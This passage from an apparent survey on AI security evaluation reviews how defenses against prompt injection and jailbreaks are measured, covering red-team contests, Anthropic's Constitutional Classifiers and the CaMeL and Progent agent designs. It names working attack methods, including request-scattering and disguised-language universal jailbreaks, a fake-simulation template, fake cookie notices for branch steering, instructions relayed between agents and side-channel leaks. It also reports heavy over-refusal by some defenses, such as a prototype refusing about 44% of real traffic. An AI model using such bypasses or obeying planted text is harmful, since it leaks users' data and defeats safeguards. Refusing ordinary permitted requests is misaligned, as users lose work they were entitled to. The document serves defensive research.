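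All of these prompts are deliberately unusual, so a 5% false positive rate on XSTest doesn't mean a guardrail will block 5% of customers' requests. Companies can measure refusals on live traffic to find the share it blocks. The suspicious-looking sets are useful for finding which harmless requests a guardrail wrongly blocks, and for comparing guardrails that make few mistakes on ordinary text.

### Damage that refusals don't reveal

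A defense can also make a model's answers worse even when the model refuses nothing. Hong and colleagues measured this for the defenses in their jailbreak comparison, using 100 multiple-choice questions and two sets of 100 open-ended prompts. One of those sets, IFEval, tests whether the model follows precise instructions, such as how to format an answer. The table shows the average changes, in percentage points, on the six models that the researchers could only query.

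| Defense | Attack success | Multiple-choice accuracy | Instructions followed (IFEval) | Refusals of open-ended prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | −23.8 | −60.6 | −54.1 | +29.5 |
| Rewriting the prompt | −22.0 | −78.5 | −60.0 | +2.6 |
| Input filter | −16.8 | −69.0 | −62.6 | +35.9 |
| JailGuard | −10.0 | −18.2 | −12.4 | +26.4 |
| SmoothLLM | −3.8 | −2.8 | −9.7 | +0.4 |

Rewriting the prompt lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 89.2% to about 11%, less than random guessing would usually achieve with four options. This defense reconstructs the user's prompt from the model's answer, so the new prompt may no longer contain the question or its options. Counting only refusals would make the defense look nearly harmless.

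The measured loss of usefulness also depends on the task. On the five open models, SmoothLLM raised multiple-choice accuracy by 1.4 points but reduced the share of IFEval instructions the models followed by 13.9 points. Testing only on multiple-choice questions would have missed this loss. PrimeGuard, the most effective of the defenses that need access to the model's internals, balanced safety and usefulness better. It reduced attack success from 37.9% to 6.9%, while lowering scores by 4.0 points on multiple-choice questions and 9.9 points on IFEval.

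For defenses that retrain the model, Jia and colleagues recommend measuring both relative and absolute utility. Relative utility is usually a win rate against a reference model. Absolute utility is the average score on tasks with known correct answers, such as accuracy for classification or overlap with a reference text for summaries. A win rate alone can hide damage when the reference model is weak, as it did for StruQ and SecAlign. For example, a defended model and its undefended original may both beat an old model 90% of the time even though the original is clearly better.

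Evaluations of agents also need to measure how many tasks the agent completes when there is no attack and how many it completes when the data contains one. A detector that halts the agent whenever it finds a planted instruction prevents the theft or leak but leaves the user's task unfinished. Anyone who can send the user an email can then stop the agent from working. A defense that removes the instruction and lets the agent continue would have the same attack success rate and be far more useful.

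### Reporting both numbers at the same setting

Raising a detector's threshold lowers its false positive rate but also makes it miss more attacks, so a false positive rate and a detection rate describe a real system only if they come from the same threshold. At its default threshold, PIGuard flags 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool results. When Zhuowen Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless results, it caught just 2.1% of the planted attacks. Horizon-Labs' detector caught 82.2% at the same false positive rate.

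The detection rate and the false positive rate also have to be measured on the same kind of input. On BIPIA, a benchmark with instructions planted in emails, tables and answers to coding questions, PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, while Horizon-Labs caught 37.7%. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, which probably explains much of its lead. A paper could report a detector's detection rate on BIPIA alongside its false positive rate on web pages, and neither figure would apply to an agent that reads calendars and bank records.

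These detection rates are optimistic because Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless inputs used to measure the false positive rate. The attacks were also static, so an adaptive attacker would probably get more attacks past every detector.

Another reason adaptive tests need false positive rates from the same setting is that a detector can be harder to bypass simply because it flags more text. PIGuard resisted attacks better than PromptGuard when Nasr and colleagues tested both on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If they used the default thresholds, PIGuard was flagging close to a third of harmless tool results, while the current PromptGuard flags fewer than 1%. That difference may explain some of PIGuard's advantage. A fair comparison would set both detectors to the same false positive rate before the attack begins.

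*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) is a good example of how to measure a defense's false positives. The defense uses a detector to decide when to push a model toward refusing. The original experiments on two of the models used only harmful prompts, so the researchers reran them in the same configuration with harmless but provocative prompts. The detector responded to none of the 100 harmless prompts and to all of the jailbroken ones.

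One of the models, RWKV-6, refused 32% of the harmless prompts with or without the defense, so the defense did not cause those refusals. But the test used only 100 harmless prompts, so the detector's actual false positive rate could still be as high as 3%.

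## Human red teams and reports on deployed systems

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Companies hire people to do this, pay bounties to outsiders who find flaws, and sponsor public contests. People still find attacks that automated tests miss. But contest organizers can't control who takes part or how hard they try, which makes the numbers hard to interpret.

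### A crowd against a search program

Besides running automated attacks, Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Each challenge combined a user's task from AgentDojo with an attacker's goal. Participants wrote the text to plant, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, and whoever wrote the shortest successful text for each challenge won $200.

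The participants and the search program attacked 29 scenarios in common. At least one participant succeeded in each of these scenarios, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. A defense that stops the search may therefore still fail against a person.

The 100% figure counts a scenario as beaten if any participant beats it, so it doesn't mean that a single human attacker would always succeed. If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of beating a scenario, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of them will, but a criminal who hired one of them at random would have only a 5% chance of success.

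Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search did better than the other two people. The search was also at a disadvantage because it ran only once per scenario, while each new participant made a fresh start. But Nasr and colleagues hid the models' names and didn't tell participants that a defense might be present, so people who had read about the defenses might have done better.

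The contest also produced success rates per submission, which are a poor guide to how well a defense works. Each defended challenge had an undefended twin with the same tasks. These are the rates for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Defense | Successful submissions without it | Successful submissions with it |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 28.8% | 43.7% |
| PromptGuard | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| Protect AI Detector | 2.9% | 4.8% |
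| Prompt Sandwiching | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| MELON | 2.7% | 0.3% |

PromptGuard only blocks text, so it is very unlikely to have made attacks easier. More likely, participants refined a text on one challenge and reused it on the other, or the two challenges attracted people of different skill. The rate depends on what participants chose to submit as well as how hard the system was to attack.

### Four contests and their numbers

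Other contests have been larger, and their organizers made different choices about what to attack and what to reward. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, describe an early one. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, had teams attack a simulated email assistant. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report on the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which the company Gray Swan AI hosted. Gray Swan also hosts the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, whose first results come from Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

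| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Over 2,800 | About 602,000 | About 78,000 | $37,500 |
| LLMail-Inject, 2024–25 | 839 | 461,640 | About 3,000 in the first of two phases | — |
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | $171,800 |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, first results | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | $40,000 |

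In HackAPrompt, participants wrote the user's message and tried to make an application print a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key. They could practice in a playground before making a formal submission. In the playground, 7.7% of prompts succeeded, compared with 83.2% in formal submissions. The second figure describes finished prompts that people had usually tested first.

Participants used ChatGPT and FLAN-T5 more than GPT-3, the playground's default model. Schulhoff and colleagues attribute this to the double points for beating ChatGPT and the separate cash prize for FLAN-T5. Participants solved nine of the ten challenges within days. Nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis and may have no solution.

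The Agent Red Teaming Challenge included 22 models and 44 scenarios, and participants could attack through the chat or through planted text. Its results give at least three success rates, depending on what is counted. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The average success rate per user session was 12.7%, presumably because a session could include several attempts. The per-session rate was 27.1% for planted text and 5.7% for direct chat. Counted by model and type of forbidden behavior, the rate was 100%, because participants caused every type in every model.

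In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, participants had to make an agent do something harmful and usually also keep the agent's final answer from revealing it. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. But persistent participants still found at least one successful attack against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. Unlike most real attackers, they could see the whole conversation and knew the exact tool call they needed to trigger.

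#### Counting teams instead of attempts

In LLMail-Inject, a successful email had to reach the assistant, get past the defenses and make the assistant send a message with exactly the right contents. Participants knew how the defenses worked, but not details such as the exact markers Spotlighting used. Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions succeeded.

Abdelnabi and colleagues considered this figure misleading because teams often failed many times while developing an attack on one level, then reused it on others. They therefore also calculated the share of teams that eventually solved a level, out of those that attempted it. The table gives this share for the fourth level, where the target was GPT-4o mini and the attacker had to steal a number from another email. The last column gives the average number of times a team failed before its first success, across all four levels.

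| Defense | Teams that succeeded | Failed tries before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | — |
| TaskTracker, which monitors the model's activations | 44.0% | 159 |
| Language model as detector | 31.8% | 506 |
| All of them together | 16.6% | — |

These figures are more useful than the "fewer than 1%" to a company choosing a defense, because they show that combining defenses helps but that even the combination failed against one team in six. The averages in the last column are rough. The standard deviation for the language-model detector is 948, so a few very persistent teams probably raised its average a lot, and the averages exclude teams that gave up.

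The organizers then strengthened the defenses and ran a second phase, in which no submission got past the full combination on GPT-4o mini. This is encouraging, but the second phase had only about a quarter as many submissions, and the organizers changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which change helped. In the first phase, almost no attack worked on the small model Phi-3 when it was defended with Spotlighting and had many emails to read, but this probably wasn't a real success for the defense. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't process the marked-up text.

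### Many successes, few methods

A contest or a red team can produce thousands of successful attacks that all use the same few tricks. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their data, but an attack that differed by a single character still counted as new. When they compared the meaning of successful attacks, they found a group of 63 near-copies that told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel. A single participant had written all 63, and the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

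The same problem can affect developers who train models on the attacks that red teams find. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reported on an experiment in which training on the larger collection of attacks usually produced the weaker defense. The experiment comes from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used programs rather than people as red-teamers. Two of these programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, attacked the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks. PISmith found 7,132 successful attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three new attacks. The strongest of these succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% of the time against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

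The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety in the programs' attacks. A program rewarded for every success can keep using the first method that works, and gains little by searching for a second. To test this explanation, they had a language model describe how each attack worked, grouped the descriptions into recurring strategies, and measured how well these strategies accounted for attacks from another source. RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and PISmith's stopped improving early, although both programs kept finding more successful attacks.

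The evidence that the larger collection makes a worse defense is weaker than the rates of 47.5% and 27.5% make it look. There were only 40 test cases, so the difference is 19 cases against 11. PISmith's collection also gave the worse result in two of the other three comparisons, but by only one or two cases, and in the third it gave the better result by one case. It is safer to conclude that a larger number of successful attacks doesn't guarantee a better defense. An agent tested against 7,000 successful attacks may have faced only a few distinct methods.

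Organizers can encourage varied attacks. In the second phase of LLMail-Inject, a filter blocked close paraphrases of first-phase attacks, so teams had to come up with new ones.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the original version, one classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from a constitution, which is a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

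Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a prototype with a bug bounty. They invited 405 people, of whom an estimated 183 actively participated, and gave them ten forbidden questions. Participants knew the system's architecture and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No participant got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic paid out $95,000 for partial successes.

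However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which would make it unusable as a product. The paper's much better-known figure, an increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points, belongs to a later version. That increase was about 19 additional refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. The later version covered only chemical weapons, and Anthropic tested it with automated attacks instead of a bounty. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. Sharma and colleagues say clearly that these were two systems, but a reader who remembers "thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak" and "0.38% more refusals" will think one system achieved both.

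The bounty also exposed problems outside the classifiers. The best reports mostly exploited the grading, either by making the question sound innocent or by getting very long answers that scored points through their length. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it worked because a software error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. The researchers don't count this as a failure of the classifiers, which is reasonable, although a real attacker could still have exploited the error.

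#### Later attacks and the successor

Red-teamers later found universal jailbreaks for a version with a realistic refusal rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set a system of the original design to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In 695,000 queries, participants found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions. Four of these got answers to all eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives, and took an average of 27 hours to find. The attacks scattered the request through a longer text or had the model answer in disguised language.

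This suggests that the prototype was strong partly because it refused so much. It doesn't contradict the 2025 result, because the system and the questions were different.

Cunningham and colleagues then tested three new designs. The first, an exchange classifier, reads the answer together with the prompt, which makes disguised language easier to recognize. The second adds a low-compute classifier that screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to one that needs more compute. The third also uses the model's own internal activations, which take almost no extra compute to read.

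| System | Refusals | Human red-teaming | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | About 44% of real traffic | About 4,720 hours | — |
| Original design, retested | 0.1% of WildChat | 695,000 queries | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.1% of WildChat | 226,000 queries | 2 |
| Two-stage system | 0.1% of WildChat, for the second stage alone | 569,000 queries | 5 |
| Final system | 0.05% of real traffic | Over 1,700 hours | — |

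The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query as the original design, but with only 15 vulnerabilities in total, this is weak evidence that it is more robust. If the two systems were equally robust and every query had the same chance of revealing a vulnerability, a result at least this favorable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time.

No bounty participant found a jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer every question in detail similar to an unprotected model's. Experts working outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty without a winner therefore shows only what its participants could do with the time and rewards they were given.

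Cunningham and colleagues report that the final system was the most robust they tested, with the fewest vulnerabilities per query. Again, no participant got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. But they may have judged this system by a stricter standard than the earlier ones, where answers with half the detail counted as a universal jailbreak. The results therefore don't rule out a jailbreak that would have met the half-detail standard.

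The refusal figure is stronger evidence. Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Some of these were presumably real attacks, so the false positive rate should be no higher than about 0.05%, or one harmless exchange in 2,000. The rate is probably higher for chemists, since the 2025 classifiers refused chemistry questions more often than others. Still, the 0.05% figure and the red-teaming results describe the same system, unlike the two best-known figures from 2025.

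### Percentages in system cards

Developers usually publish safety results for a new model in a system card, a report that accompanies its release. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports results for GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in October. The model scored 99.99% on following its standing instructions when a user's message conflicts with them, and 97.13% on resisting instructions planted in outside content. Cross takes the 97.13% figure from a blog's analysis of the system card, so it is best treated as provisional.

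These scores correspond to failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. Like any attack success rate, the 2.87% means little without knowing the type of attacker, the attempt budget, the false positive rate, and whether the test included the filters that protect the finished product.

For the same reason, one can't rank OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by comparing percentages from their system cards. The Arena provides a fairer comparison, since models from all three companies faced the same scenarios and participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Claude and GPT models did clearly better than the rest, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst. Conditions still differed slightly, because Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with its reasoning mode on and most other models ran with theirs off. The Arena also tested models without added filters, so its results are weak evidence of how well a complete product would resist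 attacks.

Such rankings go out of date quickly. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the contest, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The replay was a static test for Gemini 3 Pro, so some of the improvement might disappear if people attacked it directly.

Gray Swan has therefore repeated the Arena. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds in late 2025, early 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. It also describes a three-week bug bounty on planted instructions that targets production agents (the model together with the software around it), which are closer to what customers use.

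### What outsiders can check, and who pays

HackAPrompt's prompts are public. Abdelnabi and colleagues released their attacks, their platform and every defense except Microsoft's commercial text classifier. They published the classifier's output for each submission, so anyone can recalculate the results, but people outside Microsoft can't use this data to test new attacks on the classifier.

Gray Swan's contests are less open. Zou and colleagues planned to keep their benchmark's leaderboard private to prevent developers from overfitting to known attacks. Dziemian and colleagues published their test software and 95 attacks that worked on the open model Qwen but on no closed model. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and government institutes in the UK and the US received everything. Restricting access is reasonable because publishing attacks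 that still work would help criminals, but it prevents other researchers from checking the judge's decisions or counting how many of the 8,648 successes are near-copies.

Anthropic's results are the hardest to check. The company keeps its classifiers private and, for security reasons, leaves out some details of how it built them. Outsiders can attack the product and see whether it refuses, but only Anthropic can measure refusals across real traffic.

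Companies whose models are tested also help fund and design the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors of the Agent Red Teaming Challenge. For the Arena, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are co-authors of the paper. Gray Swan, which ranks the models, also makes Shade, an automated attacker that developers of those models use in their own evaluations.

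There is no sign that sponsorship changed the rankings. Meta had more co-authors than any other developer, but its SecAlign model did worse than the Claude and GPT models. Microsoft employees ran LLMail-Inject, and Microsoft's classifier was the weakest of the detectors. Sponsorship is more likely to influence which tests take place and what becomes public. It also gives participating developers attacks to train on before the next round. Gray Swan plans new scenarios each time, but if participants reuse their old methods, a developer that trained on the earlier attacks will look better than one that never received them.

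## Defenses that argue from design or proof

A defense that stops many attacks might still fail against another. Some researchers therefore try to prove that no attack of a certain kind can succeed if specific assumptions hold. Such a proof covers even attacks of that kind that nobody has invented yet, but not attacks of other kinds or systems that don't meet the assumptions.

### Certificates for classifiers

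In research on image classifiers, this approach goes by the name of certified robustness. The best-known method is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019. It turns an ordinary classifier f into a smoothed one. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs f on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If f gives the winning label with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

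R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. A small change to the image barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so most of them still get the old label. Developers estimate p from a sample of them, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

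This works for images because a picture looks the same to a person after a small enough change to its pixels. But jailbreakers have no reason to keep their changes small. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, point out that an attacker can add a string longer than the harmful request.

Their own method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. To stop attacks that append at most d tokens to a prompt, it deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to d. It runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Suppose the filter flags a harmful request P, and an attacker appends a string α of at most d tokens. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P, so the method blocks P + α, whatever α is.

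The certified detection rate is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on undisguised requests, which developers can measure without running any attacks. With Llama 2 as the filter, that rate was 92% on requests from AdvBench. The false positive rate also matters, because with d = 20 the filter checks up to 21 texts per prompt, and each check could flag a harmless prompt by mistake. Kumar and colleagues found that the method still correctly passed 97% of harmless prompts.

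If the attacker can insert one block of up to d tokens anywhere in a prompt of n tokens, the number of versions to check grows roughly as n × d. If the attacker can scatter the d tokens throughout the prompt, it grows as n^d. A 100-token prompt with up to five scattered tokens requires checking about 79 million versions. Kumar and colleagues also offer faster variants, one of which checks a random 30% of the shortened versions and catches over 90% of GCG's attacks. But these variants have no guarantee, so they need adaptive testing like any other filter.

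Erase-and-check's guarantee covers attacks that leave the harmful request intact and add a limited amount of text. This excludes most of the jailbreaks in earlier sections. PAIR rewrites the request, and other attacks translate it or put it into code, so deleting text can't recover the original. The guarantee also doesn't apply to the 8% of AdvBench requests that the filter missed even without an attack.

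### How CaMeL keeps data from changing the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), makes no attempt to recognize attacks. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a summary of some project notes to the project lead, whose address is in the notes. CaMeL handles this as follows:

1. A "privileged" model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but never the notes. It writes a short Python program that opens the notes, extracts the address, summarizes the text and sends the summary.
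2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the notes and stores their text in a variable that the privileged model can't see.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the notes and returns the address and the summary. It can't call any tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and passes these labels on to anything computed from that value.
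5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies. One policy might forbid emailing private notes to anyone who doesn't already have access to them.

If the notes contain an attacker's instruction to delete the user's files, the quarantined model may be fooled, but the program has no step that deletes anything. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can only follow a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information.

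The attacker can still try to make the quarantined model return the wrong address. If that works, the plan runs unchanged and sends the summary to the attacker. Only the policy in step 5 can stop this, so CaMeL without policies protects the choice of actions but not the data they use.

The guarantee assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, that the labels are right and that the interpreter works correctly. The request is not trustworthy if someone has tricked the user into pasting hostile text into it. Even when all the assumptions hold, an attacker can plant a false statement that ends up in a summary. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude such text-only harms, and that the developers demonstrated two ways secrets could leak indirectly from CaMeL.

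An attacker can also influence which part of a plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model writes a plan with many branches, such as one for closing any cookie notice that appears. An advertisement that imitates a cookie notice can get the agent to click on it, which opens the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this attack branch steering. The agent has followed its plan, so control-flow integrity is intact. Policies are little help, because a click at certain coordinates can do anything from closing a window to deleting data. Foerster and colleagues tested partial remedies, such as having a second model check what the first one saw, but these don't come with a guarantee.

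### Lost tasks

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. Ma and colleagues found much larger losses when they ran the developers' code and policies on five cheaper models in three of AgentDojo's four settings. The attack figures are for the adaptive program they also used against PIGuard.

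| Model | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

All the successful attacks on CaMeL were in the travel setting. One attacker goal there is just to make the agent recommend a certain hotel, which requires no tool call, so the successes may be text-only harms that CaMeL was not designed to stop. Some of the low attack success rates may also be due to programs that crashed before they reached the planted text.

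CaMeL fails at ordinary tasks mainly because the privileged model must commit to a plan before seeing any data. It also needs the format of each tool's results in advance. CaMeL reduces performance less with stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

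Policy checks further reduce utility. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL completes half as many AgentDojo banking tasks with its policy checks on as with them off. A utility figure measured without policies therefore can't be combined with a security claim that depends on them.

AgentDojo is also an easy test for designs that plan in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) counted only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan because of something it finds along the way. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark require this, and all include helpful third-party instructions, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. CaMeL completed none of these 60 tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. No attack succeeded either, but this is not evidence of security, since an agent that did nothing at all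 would get the same result.

The zero for completed tasks may understate what CaMeL can do. Ma and colleagues chose not to run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would need extensive policies written for each setting, and it's unclear how much of this work Li and colleagues did. Foerster and colleagues also showed that plans with enough branches can handle some unpredictable tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer use, their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

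Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls but doesn't fix a plan, also did badly on AgentDyn. With GPT-4o, the share of completed tasks fell from 53.3% to 6.7%. A language model writes Progent's rules for each task, and Li and colleagues found that it struggled to assign the right permissions when there were many tools. The mistakes built up over long tasks until almost every useful tool was blocked.

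A narrower restriction may let an agent complete more of its tasks. ROPE, a 2026 defense by some of the researchers behind Ma and colleagues' study, checks only whether sensitive values, such as the recipient of a payment, came from the user. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o mini, it lowered the share of completed tasks only from 46.7% to 43.3%, and the adaptive program succeeded 2.9% of the time. Independent tests would make this result more convincing.

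### Adaptive attacks on enforced policies

Nasr and colleagues didn't test any defense of this kind, so there is much less evidence about how well these designs resist adaptive attacks. Narisetty and colleagues' test of Progent in June 2026 is one of the few attempts. Ordinary code enforces Progent's rules, but a language model can loosen them after reading a tool's results. The researchers aimed their adaptive attack at this model by describing the harmful action as a routine step the user had already approved. This attack did worse than AgentDojo's standard attack.

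The overall rates, 2.6% for the adaptive attack and 4.2% for the standard one, are averages over three settings, and in one of them, the office suite, no attack succeeded even without a defense. The other two give a more informative picture:

| Setting | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |

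An attacker who chose the better attack for each setting would succeed 3.7% of the time in banking and 10.8% in Slack. Narisetty and colleagues ran the experiment three times and got nearly the same results, with a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points for the adaptive average. But they used the same cases and attack template each time, so the small spread doesn't show how well other attacks would work. The agent was also a weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, and Progent lowered the share of tasks it completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. The researchers' company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle, though the researchers are careful not to claim too much.

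Progent's developers had tested similar attacks on its rule-writing model and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. But Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded much more often, 31.0% of the time, against Progent on AgentDyn's everyday tasks with GPT-4o mini. The agent completed only 5% of its tasks. Even perfect enforcement is of little use if the rules allow the attacker's actions and block the ones the user needs.

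Nobody in these studies tried to reach the attacker's goal using only actions that the policy allows, though this may be the most promising attack. Narisetty and colleagues name it as the next experiment.

### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues asked whether CaMeL's guarantee holds when several agents work together. They built a system in which a coordinating agent gives tasks to a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

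The database agent and the coordinator both treated the planted text as untrusted data. But the coordinator included the text in its message to the messaging agent, which treats everything from the coordinator as a trusted user request. The messaging agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step to its plan that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that control-flow integrity fails in any such hierarchy of two or more agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data. They assume only that users can ask for ordinary combinations of steps, such as passing one tool's result to another agent.

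Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of data values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model never has access to the data values. The team tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attack cases for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

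The 0.2% corresponds to about nine successes in 4,745 runs, all with GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Someone testing only the other three models would have seen no successful attacks on a design proven to be vulnerable. The 0.0% is also weak evidence of security, because the team ran all these tests without any policies. An attacker could in principle still have changed the contents of permitted actions, as with the wrong email address. The benchmark's fixed attacks evidently did little to exploit this.

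### Checking the code and the policies

A proof about a design also doesn't guarantee that the software follows the design. Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL's implementation. In one, a program is supposed to keep a bank balance secret. CaMeL marks a variable as secret if a step that depends on the balance changes it, but not if that step is skipped. If the program skips the step only when the balance is high, anyone who sees the unmarked variable can tell that the balance is high. In the other, CaMeL retries a program after a policy blocks it. Whether a run was blocked reveals one bit of information, and repeated retries can reveal the whole secret.

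An attacker who can only plant text in data can't write the program, so they could exploit the first leak only if a trusted plan happened to contain this pattern. Even so, the interpreter doesn't fully enforce the rule it is supposed to. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry programs, but it inherits the other leak. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose flexible features make it hard to analyze how information flows through a program before running it.

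Garby and colleagues instead designed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and proved security theorems about its interpreter in the proof checker Lean. Their main theorem is that changing secret or untrusted inputs can't change the probabilities of outputs that shouldn't depend on them, except by affecting whether the program finishes. Because the theorem applies to the interpreter itself, the code has much less room to differ from the design.

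An agent sometimes has to act on untrusted data, for example to pay the amount on a bill. LLMbda therefore lets a plan "endorse" a piece of data, which marks it as trusted from then on. An agent built this way completed about as many AgentDojo banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both successful attacks, the plan had endorsed the attacker's data. The theorem makes an exception for endorsed data, so these attacks did not violate it.

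## Comparison with the literature on adversarial examples

Researchers who defend image classifiers went through a similar cycle of strong claims and failures about ten years earlier. Their record is long enough to give some evidence on whether stricter evaluation leads to better defenses.

### How to fool an image classifier

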